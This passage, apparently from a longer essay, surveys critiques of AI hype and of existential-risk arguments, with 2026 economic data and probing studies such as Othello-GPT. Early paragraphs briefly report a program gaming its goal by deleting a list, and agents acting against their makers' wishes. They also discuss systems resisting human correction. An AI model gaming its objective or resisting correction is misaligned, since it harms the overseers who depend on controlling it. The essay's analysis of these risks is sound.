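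The premise that loss of control requires understanding and intent is doubtful. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Garrison Lovely (2024) mentions a program that was supposed to eliminate the sorting errors in a list and deleted the list, since an empty list has no errors. Nobody thinks the program understood this or intended harm. The process that produced it favoured whatever scored well, and its makers had not ruled out deleting the list. According to Lovely, researchers fear that a much more capable system would treat people as an obstacle to its goal, without malice. He quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

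Still, the owner of the list could restore it and fix the program. Losing control of AI would mean that people tried and failed to correct a system, which takes more than a badly chosen goal. But even this may not require understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. A chess program has no communicative intent and no concept of a king, yet it can counter nearly everything a human opponent tries because it can calculate how the game will develop after each move. A system that resisted correction in the real world would need to predict how people and computers respond to its actions, and to keep acting on those predictions for a long time. Whether language models can do this is a question about their capabilities.

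Some sceptics made the argument in this more testable form. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute all told Lovely that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI systems becoming more autonomous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seemed to agree that the systems of 2023 did not act independently enough to worry about. This view was reasonable at the time but unlikely to stay true for long, because the companies were trying hard to make their systems more autonomous. Altman told the Financial Times that year that OpenAI would make its agents "more and more powerful", and by 2026 AI companies were reporting agents that had acted against their wishes.

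The argument also applies only to language models, while many people who warn of catastrophe are worried about a wider range of systems. Bostrom made his case in *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before ChatGPT. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the assumption that such warnings are "exclusively about LLMs [large language models]". Another answered that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". If both are right, the danger would come from some later kind of system.

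A system also doesn't have to act on its own to be dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human-level intelligence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited and who also objected, told Reuters much the same. Her research concerned how the AI of the time could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. A program's lack of understanding makes this danger worse, because an official who relies on its fluent advice is in the position of A in the octopus story, with more at stake. This argument would have been a natural extension of the parrots paper, which had already described how people come to trust text that nobody vouches for.

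### Whether doom is advertising

An essay in The Wire Science summarizes the second argument as "Doomsaying is great marketing." On this view, warning that AI could end humanity makes it seem extremely powerful, which pushes businesses to buy it before their competitors do and governments to keep China from getting ahead. Bender was still making this argument in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as telling the BBC that such warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

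The argument can be about why executives warn of extinction, whether the warnings help them sell, or whether the warnings are true, and each question needs different evidence.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no chatbot to sell, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Lovely points out that Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI approached profitability. In January 2023 he was still describing the worst case as "lights out". In May, under oath, he answered a similar question from senators without mentioning extinction, and in November he said he did not think we would all go extinct. If he had believed that warning of extinction helped sell the product, he probably would not have toned down the warnings just as sales took off. But he signed the extinction statement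 two weeks after his Senate appearance, so his change of tone was not as steady as these quotations suggest.

Many of the signatories had nothing to sell. By Lovely's count, nearly 700 people signed the statement, most of them academics. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed, and no executive from Meta did. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, shared the suspicion that the industry was using the fear of extinction for its own ends. Lovely asks why the heads of the largest technology companies didn't sign if they wanted to spread that fear. The question is a good one about Amazon but weaker about the industry as a whole, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. According to the post *Statement on AI Extinction*, so did executives from Microsoft and Google.

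Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist known for her research on biased AI systems, suggested a more believable motive. She told Lovely that if technology companies have to be the villain, they would rather it be for something "abstract and long-term". A general warning about the future restricts a company much less than a specific rule about a product already on sale, and the companies' lobbying fits this motive. Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, then threatened to leave the European Union if its rules became too strict, but soon took the threat back. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, lobbied to keep models like the one behind ChatGPT out of the EU's AI Act.

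There is better evidence that the warnings worked as advertising, whatever the motive. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea that AI could kill everyone, had also done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task.) Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get early funding, and Altman considered him critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but some of his readers mainly concluded that the technology would be very important. The philosopher Émile Torres told Popular Science, for its article *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, billionaires had believed them, and the longtermists were now alarmed by the result.

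None of this shows that the warnings are false. When an executive has something to gain from a claim, we should give the executive's word less weight and look at what other people think. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the risk. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and LeCun, was an academic. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. But Bengio told Lovely that even in late 2023 perhaps 5 percent of researchers in the field paid attention to the question, so many respondents may have been giving a number to something they had hardly thought about. The risk could still turn out to be negligible. Oil companies profited from denying climate change, and AI companies may profit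 from predicting disaster, but we have to study the climate and the AI systems to find out whether either danger is real.

Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, found the accusation baffling. She told Lovely that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because it implies that the law should restrict these companies very strictly.

### Whether doom distracts from present harms

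The distraction argument is the most practical of the three and the only one that researchers have tested in experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

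Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average effect of the existential headlines on these ratings.

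| Rating | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines raised concern about existential risk, mostly without lowering concern about immediate harms. In February, they raised concern about immediate harms too. In May, that concern fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. It disappeared when they repeated the measurement in June with more people. The June result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points, but not much more.

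In the June experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who approached the subject from a campaigner's perspective, found that messages about extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, warnings about extinction are a rather poor way to distract the public from immediate harms.

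These experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. A person can give two dangers a high rating, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study. It concludes that the findings count against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation, which were the critics' main concern.

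Lovely cites an estimate that annual funding for AI safety start-ups and nonprofits roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, to $144 million. He could find no equivalent figure for AI ethics. Raji told him that one side has "just way more money and power", which she thought explained much of the hostility between the two. But companies invested over $600 billion in AI from 2020 to 2022, so annual safety funding was less than a thousandth of average annual investment. Much of the safety money came from donors specifically interested in existential risk, and nobody has shown that they would otherwise have spent it on work to reduce algorithmic bias.

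The critics have a stronger case on regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results, but only for models probably larger than any they had trained by then. Myers West called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung, a policy researcher on the safety side, told Lovely that he wanted some regulation of the most capable current models too, but that rules for systems that did not yet exist would be "a lot more politically viable". In effect, he conceded Raji's point about what companies prefer. The testing requirement is one provision of a long order, so it shows how distraction might happen but not how often it did.

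Other institutions considered both present harms and future risks. The declaration that 28 countries signed at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 recognised existing harms as well as the risk of losing control. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a House of Lords report that described apocalyptic fears as exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute itself joined Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, in a letter asking for American laws to address both present and future harms.

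Even so, some people on the safety side had earned the criticism. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in 2022 that some of those who worked on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate problems. When CNN asked Hinton why he had not supported Gebru after Google pushed her out, he replied that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. After that answer, people who had signed the letter in her defence would find it hard to believe there was room for both sets of concerns.

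### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Gebru had called the fear of extinction a distraction, and in a 2024 paper in First Monday she and Torres went further, arguing that the attempt to build AGI, including the part concerned with safety, has its origins in eugenics. The year before, they had coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideologies they held responsible: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and the next three are related movements that expect technology to transform humanity or spread it through space. Rationalists here are the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them are longtermists.

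The claimed link to eugenics is partly historical. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and transhumanists also want to improve on human beings, though by different means. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI. They write that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. They recommend that researchers work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build a system that is supposed to know everything.

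Some people in the industry fit this description. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from this as "speciesist". It is reasonable to notice that these men have a low opinion of human beings as they are, and to ask where it comes from.

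But the acronym also covers people who are bitterly opposed to each other. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his manifesto of October 2023. A month later, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, a leading accelerationist called effective altruists "basically terrorists". Yudkowsky wants an international ban on large training runs, backed by military force. A theory that attributes the same motives to the people building AGI and to those who would bomb a data centre to prevent it explains little about either. Gebru and Torres recommend not building AGI at all, and on that question they are closer to Yudkowsky than to Altman.

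An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it is true. A worry about losing control of machines could be sound even if some of the first people to have it held ugly views, just as the statistical methods that the eugenicist Francis Galton developed still work. The worry doesn't depend on longtermism either. If AI killed everyone, it would kill everyone now alive, and people can object to that without caring about trillions of future digital minds. Bengio, who thinks Sutton and Page are "playing dice with humanity's future", came to the subject after a career in mainstream machine learning. The history may still help in judging whom the companies have in mind when they promise to benefit "humanity".

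### Left-wing writers who took the risk seriously

Lovely's essay was the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue on AI. He wrote that socialists usually discussed AI in terms of discrimination or automation, and that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility of it killing everyone. He thought the silence was a political mistake as well as an intellectual one. Politicians of both parties were becoming alarmed about AI, and they would listen to certain technologists if nobody else admitted how quickly it was improving. He argued that socialists were "ceding their seat at the table" by refusing to engage with what future systems could do.

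Lovely makes a socialist case for taking extinction seriously. He argues that companies race for market share and leave everyone else to bear the risk. A compliant AGI would be the worker that capitalists have always wanted, with no need for sleep or bathroom breaks, but the qualities that make it attractive to employers would also make it hard to control. Corporations already pursue a simple goal, profit, at the expense of things people care about, so he thinks the left should find it easy to imagine a machine that does the same. He concludes that the conflict is "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and both the ethics and the safety campaigners on the other.

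The analogy between a corporation and a misaligned AI makes the danger easier to picture, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real or near. To argue that it is, Lovely relies on trends in computing power and on the failure of confident predictions. In January 2022 LeCun had said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT got this right within a year. One wrong forecast is little evidence about extinction, but it is a reason not to base one's politics on claims about what language models will never do.

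Lovely was not a typical Jacobin reader who had changed his mind. He disclosed in the essay that he had donated to causes that effective altruists favour, had organised a local group and had once received a grant from one of the movement's funds. He also wrote that he had long been wary of its focus on AI, given how much avoidable suffering there was already. His background makes the essay weaker evidence of a shift in left-wing opinion, but the magazine's editors chose to put it on the cover. They later published his attack on the governor of California's veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the technology industry had opposed, as Jacobin's *Garrison Lovely* page records. Another left-wing magazine interviewed him about the risks for Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*

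He was not alone. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement, according to a reader's comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*. The algorithmic fairness researcher Kristian Lum tweeted in May 2023 that the one existential risk she was certain language models posed was to the credibility of her own field, AI ethics, if its members kept "pushing the snake oil narrative about them".

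## 2024 and 2025: the case that the AI industry is a con

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) said little about the AI business, but four years later Bender and Hanna devoted a book to it, *The AI Con*. A product can be worth a lot without understanding anything, so the claim that language models don't understand text isn't enough to show that the industry is a con. The argument also needs the premise that AI companies are selling understanding, or something that requires it, such as a replacement for a teacher or a radiologist. If they are, showing that a language model only predicts text also shows that customers won't get what they are paying for.

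In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender explains Sam Altman's tweet about being a stochastic parrot as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his claim to be creating AI. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she said that people first used the phrase to refer to the paper, then for the claim that language models don't understand, and then as an insult. The last use surprised her, since she doesn't think a language model is the kind of thing one can insult. But she and Hanna also call the models "synthetic text extruding machines", a name closer to a warning to customers than to a finding in linguistics, and she chose "extrude" because "it's a little gross".

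Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, relies on the parrot description more heavily. He writes that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do", because the description is true of how they work. But he then argues from what they can't do, saying that ChatGPT lost at chess to a games console from 1978 because it doesn't reason. If it doesn't matter what the models can do, the result of a chess game isn't evidence for or against the description. His economic argument is better, and it doesn't need the parrot description. If a program makes things up unpredictably, someone has to check everything it produces, and the checking uses up much of the saving. We can find out how often this is true by measuring errors and working time.

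### What "AI" names and who gains from the name

Bender and Hanna deny that "artificial intelligence" names a coherent set of technologies. In a passage quoted in *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, they write that people use the term when they stand to profit from others believing that their technology resembles humans and can do what "intrinsically" requires human judgment, perception or creativity. John McCarthy coined the term in a 1955 grant proposal. Bender says he needed a label that would unite a mix of research problems, appeal to the funder and set the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics.

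She lists many things now called AI, from software that calculates the shapes of proteins to systems that recommend videos or are said to recognise criminals from photographs. She argues that the common label suggests a single machine that can learn anything, when people built each system for its own purpose. The warning is useful, because AI's success with proteins is no evidence that a chatbot will work in a hospital. The argument is weaker for language models, since one chatbot can translate, write code and answer questions about the law. The term "AI" may also turn out to be accurate, even if somebody chose it to please a funder.

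Hanna told KQED that the main players in the "hype machine" are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and their chip suppliers. Bender added the managers who tell their staff to use AI. Some believe in it, she said, and others use it as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted. She said sellers excuse a product's faults by describing what a later version will do, a technique she calls "citations to the future". Nobody sells a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by promising that the next model will get 50. She is right about customers, who should judge what they are buying today. But a union negotiating a three-year contract, or a legislator writing a law, has to estimate what the technology will do next, and can't do that by looking only at its present faults.

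In the book, Bender and Hanna predict that AI probably won't take your job, "but it will make your job a lot shittier" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). According to the design magazine Eye, they also argue that an executive who threatens to replace you with AI is in effect threatening to replace you with "stolen data" and other people's overwork. In *Beyond the Hype*, their own summary for Next Big Idea Club, they use the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as their example. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from replacing writers with AI or making writers use it.

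Bender and Hanna advise readers to resist being impressed, to examine claims about AI closely and to ask who gains power from them. Bender recommends naming the people a sentence leaves out, so that "AI needs lots of data" becomes a statement that certain companies are collecting lots of data. Readers are meant to use these skills at work, in shops, when reading the news and as voters. The advice is good for dealing with any industry, and most of it would still be good if the models were extremely capable.

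### Doctorow and the reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, thinks AI is the latest story that tech companies have told investors about where growth will come from, after online video, cryptocurrency and the metaverse. He made this argument in a speech at the University of Washington on 4 December 2025, and posted the text, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, on his blog, Pluralistic. A company that already has 90% of its market needs such a story, he argues, because its share price depends on expected growth. Investors, he says, were paying $36 for every dollar that Amazon earned, because they expected it to keep growing, and only $10 for every dollar that the retailer Target earned. If they stopped expecting that growth and valued Amazon like Target, its shares would lose 72% of their value. Facebook lost $240 billion in market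 value in one day in 2022 after reporting slightly slower growth than it had forecast.

This gives Google and Meta a motive to promote AI whether or not it works, so the motive isn't evidence either way. It also doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were new companies with no mature monopoly to disguise.

According to Doctorow, investors believe that AI will do your job, and that your boss will fire you, keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. He says that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can persuade your boss that it can. In his hospital example, an honest use of AI would give radiologists a second opinion on each scan. They might read 98 scans a day instead of 100 and miss fewer tumours, but this would cost the hospital money. The salesman instead proposes firing nine-tenths of the radiologists, which saves $20 million a year, and paying $10 million of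 that for the AI. The remaining radiologists approve the machine's diagnoses very quickly and take the blame when it misses a tumour.

Doctorow calls such a worker a reverse centaur, meaning a person who assists a machine. A centaur is a person whom a machine assists. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* gives an example of each from Doctorow's own trade. He once ran 30 hours of podcasts through a transcription model on his laptop to find a quotation, then checked it against the recording. Another freelance writer put together nearly all of a 64-page newspaper supplement, a job that would once have taken dozens of people, and the supplement recommended books that a chatbot had invented. The two men used similar technology, but only Doctorow could decide when to use it and how much time to spend checking.

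This distinction explains why some people love AI and others hate it, and it doesn't depend on any view of what a language model is. But Doctorow also calls AI "just a word guessing program", and infers that its mistakes must be especially hard to spot. He describes a model that guesses the name of a software library from the pattern of similar names. The library doesn't exist, so a criminal creates one under that name and fills it with malicious code. This is a real danger, but programmers can automatically check names against a list of trusted libraries. Doctorow also says that a model can only predict words from past text, but this leaves out training on checked answers, which rewards code that works.

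He uses the same description to dismiss AI safety. Expecting a word-guessing program to become sentient, he says, is like breeding faster and faster horses and expecting one to give birth to a locomotive. That is a fair reply to people who expect sentience, but a system can escape human control without being sentient. He also argues that a ban on exterminating humanity would cost the companies nothing, since none of them has budgeted for income from it. That is true, but a limit on training larger models would cost them a lot.

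### How something useless could threaten a job

These writers can seem to say both that AI is useless and that it is destroying people's livelihoods. The editors of the literary magazine n+1 came close to saying both in a 2025 essay, which Truthdig also published as *Large Language Muddle*. They begin with the threat of "mass unemployment events" for copywriters, translators and illustrators. Later, citing Bender, they call AI "the weak, narrow, crude machine".

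Doctorow's example of the salesman resolves the contradiction, because an employer can replace people with something worse. By his figures, the hospital gains $10 million a year from the deal, so it comes out ahead as long as the extra missed tumours cost it less than that. Harm to patients affects that calculation only through lawsuits and lost business. The hospital can tolerate more mistakes if it can blame them on the remaining radiologists.

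So the reply works when the mistakes hurt someone other than the employer, or take years to come to light. It also works when customers can't judge the quality or have nowhere else to go, as with a company that answers complaints only by chatbot. It works less well when mistakes quickly cost the employer money. An airline whose booking software keeps losing reservations will find out the same day. An employer who was fooled can hire people again, though Doctorow warns that by then they may have left the trade. Deception can therefore explain a wave of foolish layoffs, but it doesn't explain well why employers would keep using AI for years in work whose results they can see. The more likely reason is that the work is good enough for the price.

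Blix and Glimmer think even this gives too much importance to whether the people selling AI are lying. They agree with Bender and Hanna that claims about automation are advertising, but say the advertising is meant for investors and employers, while workers hear it as a threat. They compare it to the compulsory meetings at which employers warn staff against joining a union. In their view, the threat works as long as replacement is possible, because a substitute for a worker's skills lowers the price of those skills even if the employer never buys it. They expect to see licensed therapists supervising ten chats at once, and programmers with a few weeks' training earning unskilled wages.

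They make a similar argument about government. The US State Department has used AI to search for non-citizens whose visas it might cancel over what they have said. Such a system will flag the wrong people. But if the aim is to frighten people into silence, its mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Pointing out the errors would then give the department no reason to stop using it.

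This is a strong objection to treating "hype" as the main problem, and it comes from people who agree with Bender about meaning. Blix and Glimmer write that language models are "incapable of not bullshitting". However, they offer no figures on wages, and which workers lose pay, and how much, must still depend partly on what the models can do. A bad chatbot may hold down the pay of people who write product descriptions, but it won't do much to the pay of surgeons.

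Doctorow's political strategy also depends on AI making the product worse, because he wants a coalition of workers and customers. He has cancer, and he wants patients to side with radiologists, but he admits that if AI made radiology accurate and almost free, a patient might feel sorry for the radiologists and still choose the AI. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler praises the reverse centaur as an analogy but thinks that critics who tell people AI will blow over are giving harmful advice, like telling workers in the 1980s not to bother with computers. By June 2026 Doctorow was putting less weight on how well AI works. The introduction to his Jacobin interview, *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, describes worrying about whether AI can do your job as "a blind alley", though it still says that the systems can't do what the salesmen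 promise.

### "Fake and sucks"

The technology journalist Casey Newton had attacked arguments like these in December 2024. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divides critics into two camps. One, mostly outside the industry, thinks that AI "is fake and sucks". The other, mostly people who build or study it, thinks that it is "real and dangerous", and Newton sided with them. In his account, the first camp reasons that language models predict text without understanding concepts, so they can't become superintelligent; that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains; and that these limits are permanent, so the companies will probably never get their money back.

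Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the following year. The number of users shows that people found the product worth their time. The planned spending is much weaker evidence, because whether the companies were spending wisely was in dispute. Newton also defined "real" as a genuine innovation likely to "sustain a large and profitable industry", so a technology that works well but loses money would count as fake. He separated the critics into camps but, like many of them, did not separate claims about what AI can do from claims about the AI industry.

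Casey Newton's main example was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had mocked mistakes by GPT-2 and GPT-3 that GPT-4 later avoided on the same questions. Marcus told him that companies had trained the new models on the published examples and that the models still failed on slight variations. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called some of Newton's essay "dead-on" but said that as a whole it was badly thought out. Newton himself wrote that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive by some other method, so the only critic he discussed at length didn't belong in the camp he was describing.

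Others objected to how Newton had divided AI's critics into camps. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* accused him of repeating the industry's talking points and attacking a straw man. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real and the hype is manufactured, a position Newton had left out. Benjamin Riley replied with a typology of sceptics. They were right that many critics thought AI both flawed and dangerous, but some critics did reason as Newton described. The following year, n+1's editors argued that a model only recombines its training text, that progress "will stall" and that the bubble "will burst".

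The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fit neither of Newton's camps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital or a bank takes much longer to find good uses for it, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about the future, and they have criticised many false claims about AI. But they don't infer from how language models work that the models are useless. Their position differs from that of *The AI Con* because they expect AI to have large effects, even if those effects arrive slowly.

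### What the figures showed in 2026

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. That is hard to explain as a trick on customers, who can cancel. But revenue isn't profit, and the more careful version of the claim that the industry is a con concerns the size of the investment. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026) frames the question as whether language models create enough value to justify investment in the trillions, rather than whether they have value at all.

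The bet on AI is very large. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, data-centre sales come to around $430 billion a year, more than four times what the two leading AI companies were taking in that summer. The comparison is rough, because the chips last for several years and many of them go to companies such as Google and Meta that earn money in other ways. Nvidia's profits show only that its customers expect AI to make money.

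Evidence from businesses that use AI is more mixed. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. The companies judged their own results, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, but most companies still reported no effect.

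The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Construction adds to GDP even if nobody uses the building, so the increase is not evidence that AI is useful. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

Controlled studies show why the average gain might be small even though some people gain a lot. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave several hundred professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they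 knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR found it hard to repeat the experiment, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In February 2026, it said the tools were probably now speeding programmers up.

The programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much time AI saves, including a manager's. But the studies used models that are now old, and none of the studies supports the view that the technology is a fraud. The figures for 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption better than they fit *The AI Con*, though revenue has grown faster than one would expect of a normal technology.

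### What a burst bubble would show

The bubble hadn't burst by December 2026. If it does, that will show that investors overpaid, not that the models don't work. Altman, whom n+1's editors cite as admitting to a bubble, said in August 2025 that investors were overexcited and also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Both can be true, and rapid progress could even contribute to a bust. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, so a company that borrowed heavily to build an expensive model could go bankrupt when a competitor soon offers the same thing for far less.

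Doctorow partly agrees. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), he had already pointed out that the fraudulent telecoms company WorldCom left behind fibre-optic cable, some of which now carries his own internet connection. He expects the AI bubble to leave cheap chips, skilled statisticians and small free models that run on a laptop. He thinks most of the largest models will disappear because nobody will be able to afford the data centres. But whoever buys a bankrupt company's models needs only enough customers to cover the cost of running them, not the cost of training them, just as AT&T could use WorldCom's cable without repaying WorldCom's investors.

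Earlier crashes in AI funding are a poor guide to what the technology could eventually do. Bender's encyclopedia article describes how American funding fell after a critical report in 1966, and British funding after another in 1973. Both reports found great enthusiasm but disappointing results, which was fair about the systems of their day. But the 1966 report was about machine translation, which hundreds of millions of people now use. Research on the practical problems continued after the cuts, often without the name "AI".

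## 2022 to 2026: what tests of the models showed

If a language model only recombines text it has seen, as the parrot description says, it should have no internal model of what the text is about, it shouldn't plan ahead, and it should fail at problems unlike those in its training data. Since 2022, researchers have tested all three predictions, either by examining the numbers inside models or by giving models problems to solve.

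### A board game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour, so the legal moves depend on the position of the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. They did not give it the board or the rules. Its tokens were 60 labels such as E3 and D6, with no information about which squares are next to each other.

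The move that the trained model rated most likely was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the state of the board could be worked out from the model's internal calculations. A language model calculates its prediction in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained probes, which are much smaller programs, to work out from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. They then tested the probes on positions not used in training.

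| Network | Illegal moves | Squares the best probe got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The probe does better even on an untrained network, because random calculations preserve some information about the moves. Training the network reduced the probe's error rate from 25.4% to 1.7%.

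A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the internal board. They adjusted the model's numbers partway through its calculation until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then let the model finish. If the model used this board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the edited position, and they did. On average, the model's list of legal moves contained 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. Another 1,000 tests used edited positions that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have copied the answers from its training data. The average in those tests was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

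Later researchers found the same thing by other methods. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy. But Othello is simple, and a list of moves determines the position exactly, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes. The experiments show that a model can learn to track the state of a game by predicting its moves, but they don't measure how much a chatbot has learned about the real world.

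### A robot and its programs

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on program code could not learn what programs do, because the code doesn't show them running. Jin and Rinard (2023) tested something close to this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a model on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The text preceding each program showed five grids before and after it ran, but not the steps in between. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4% of the time.

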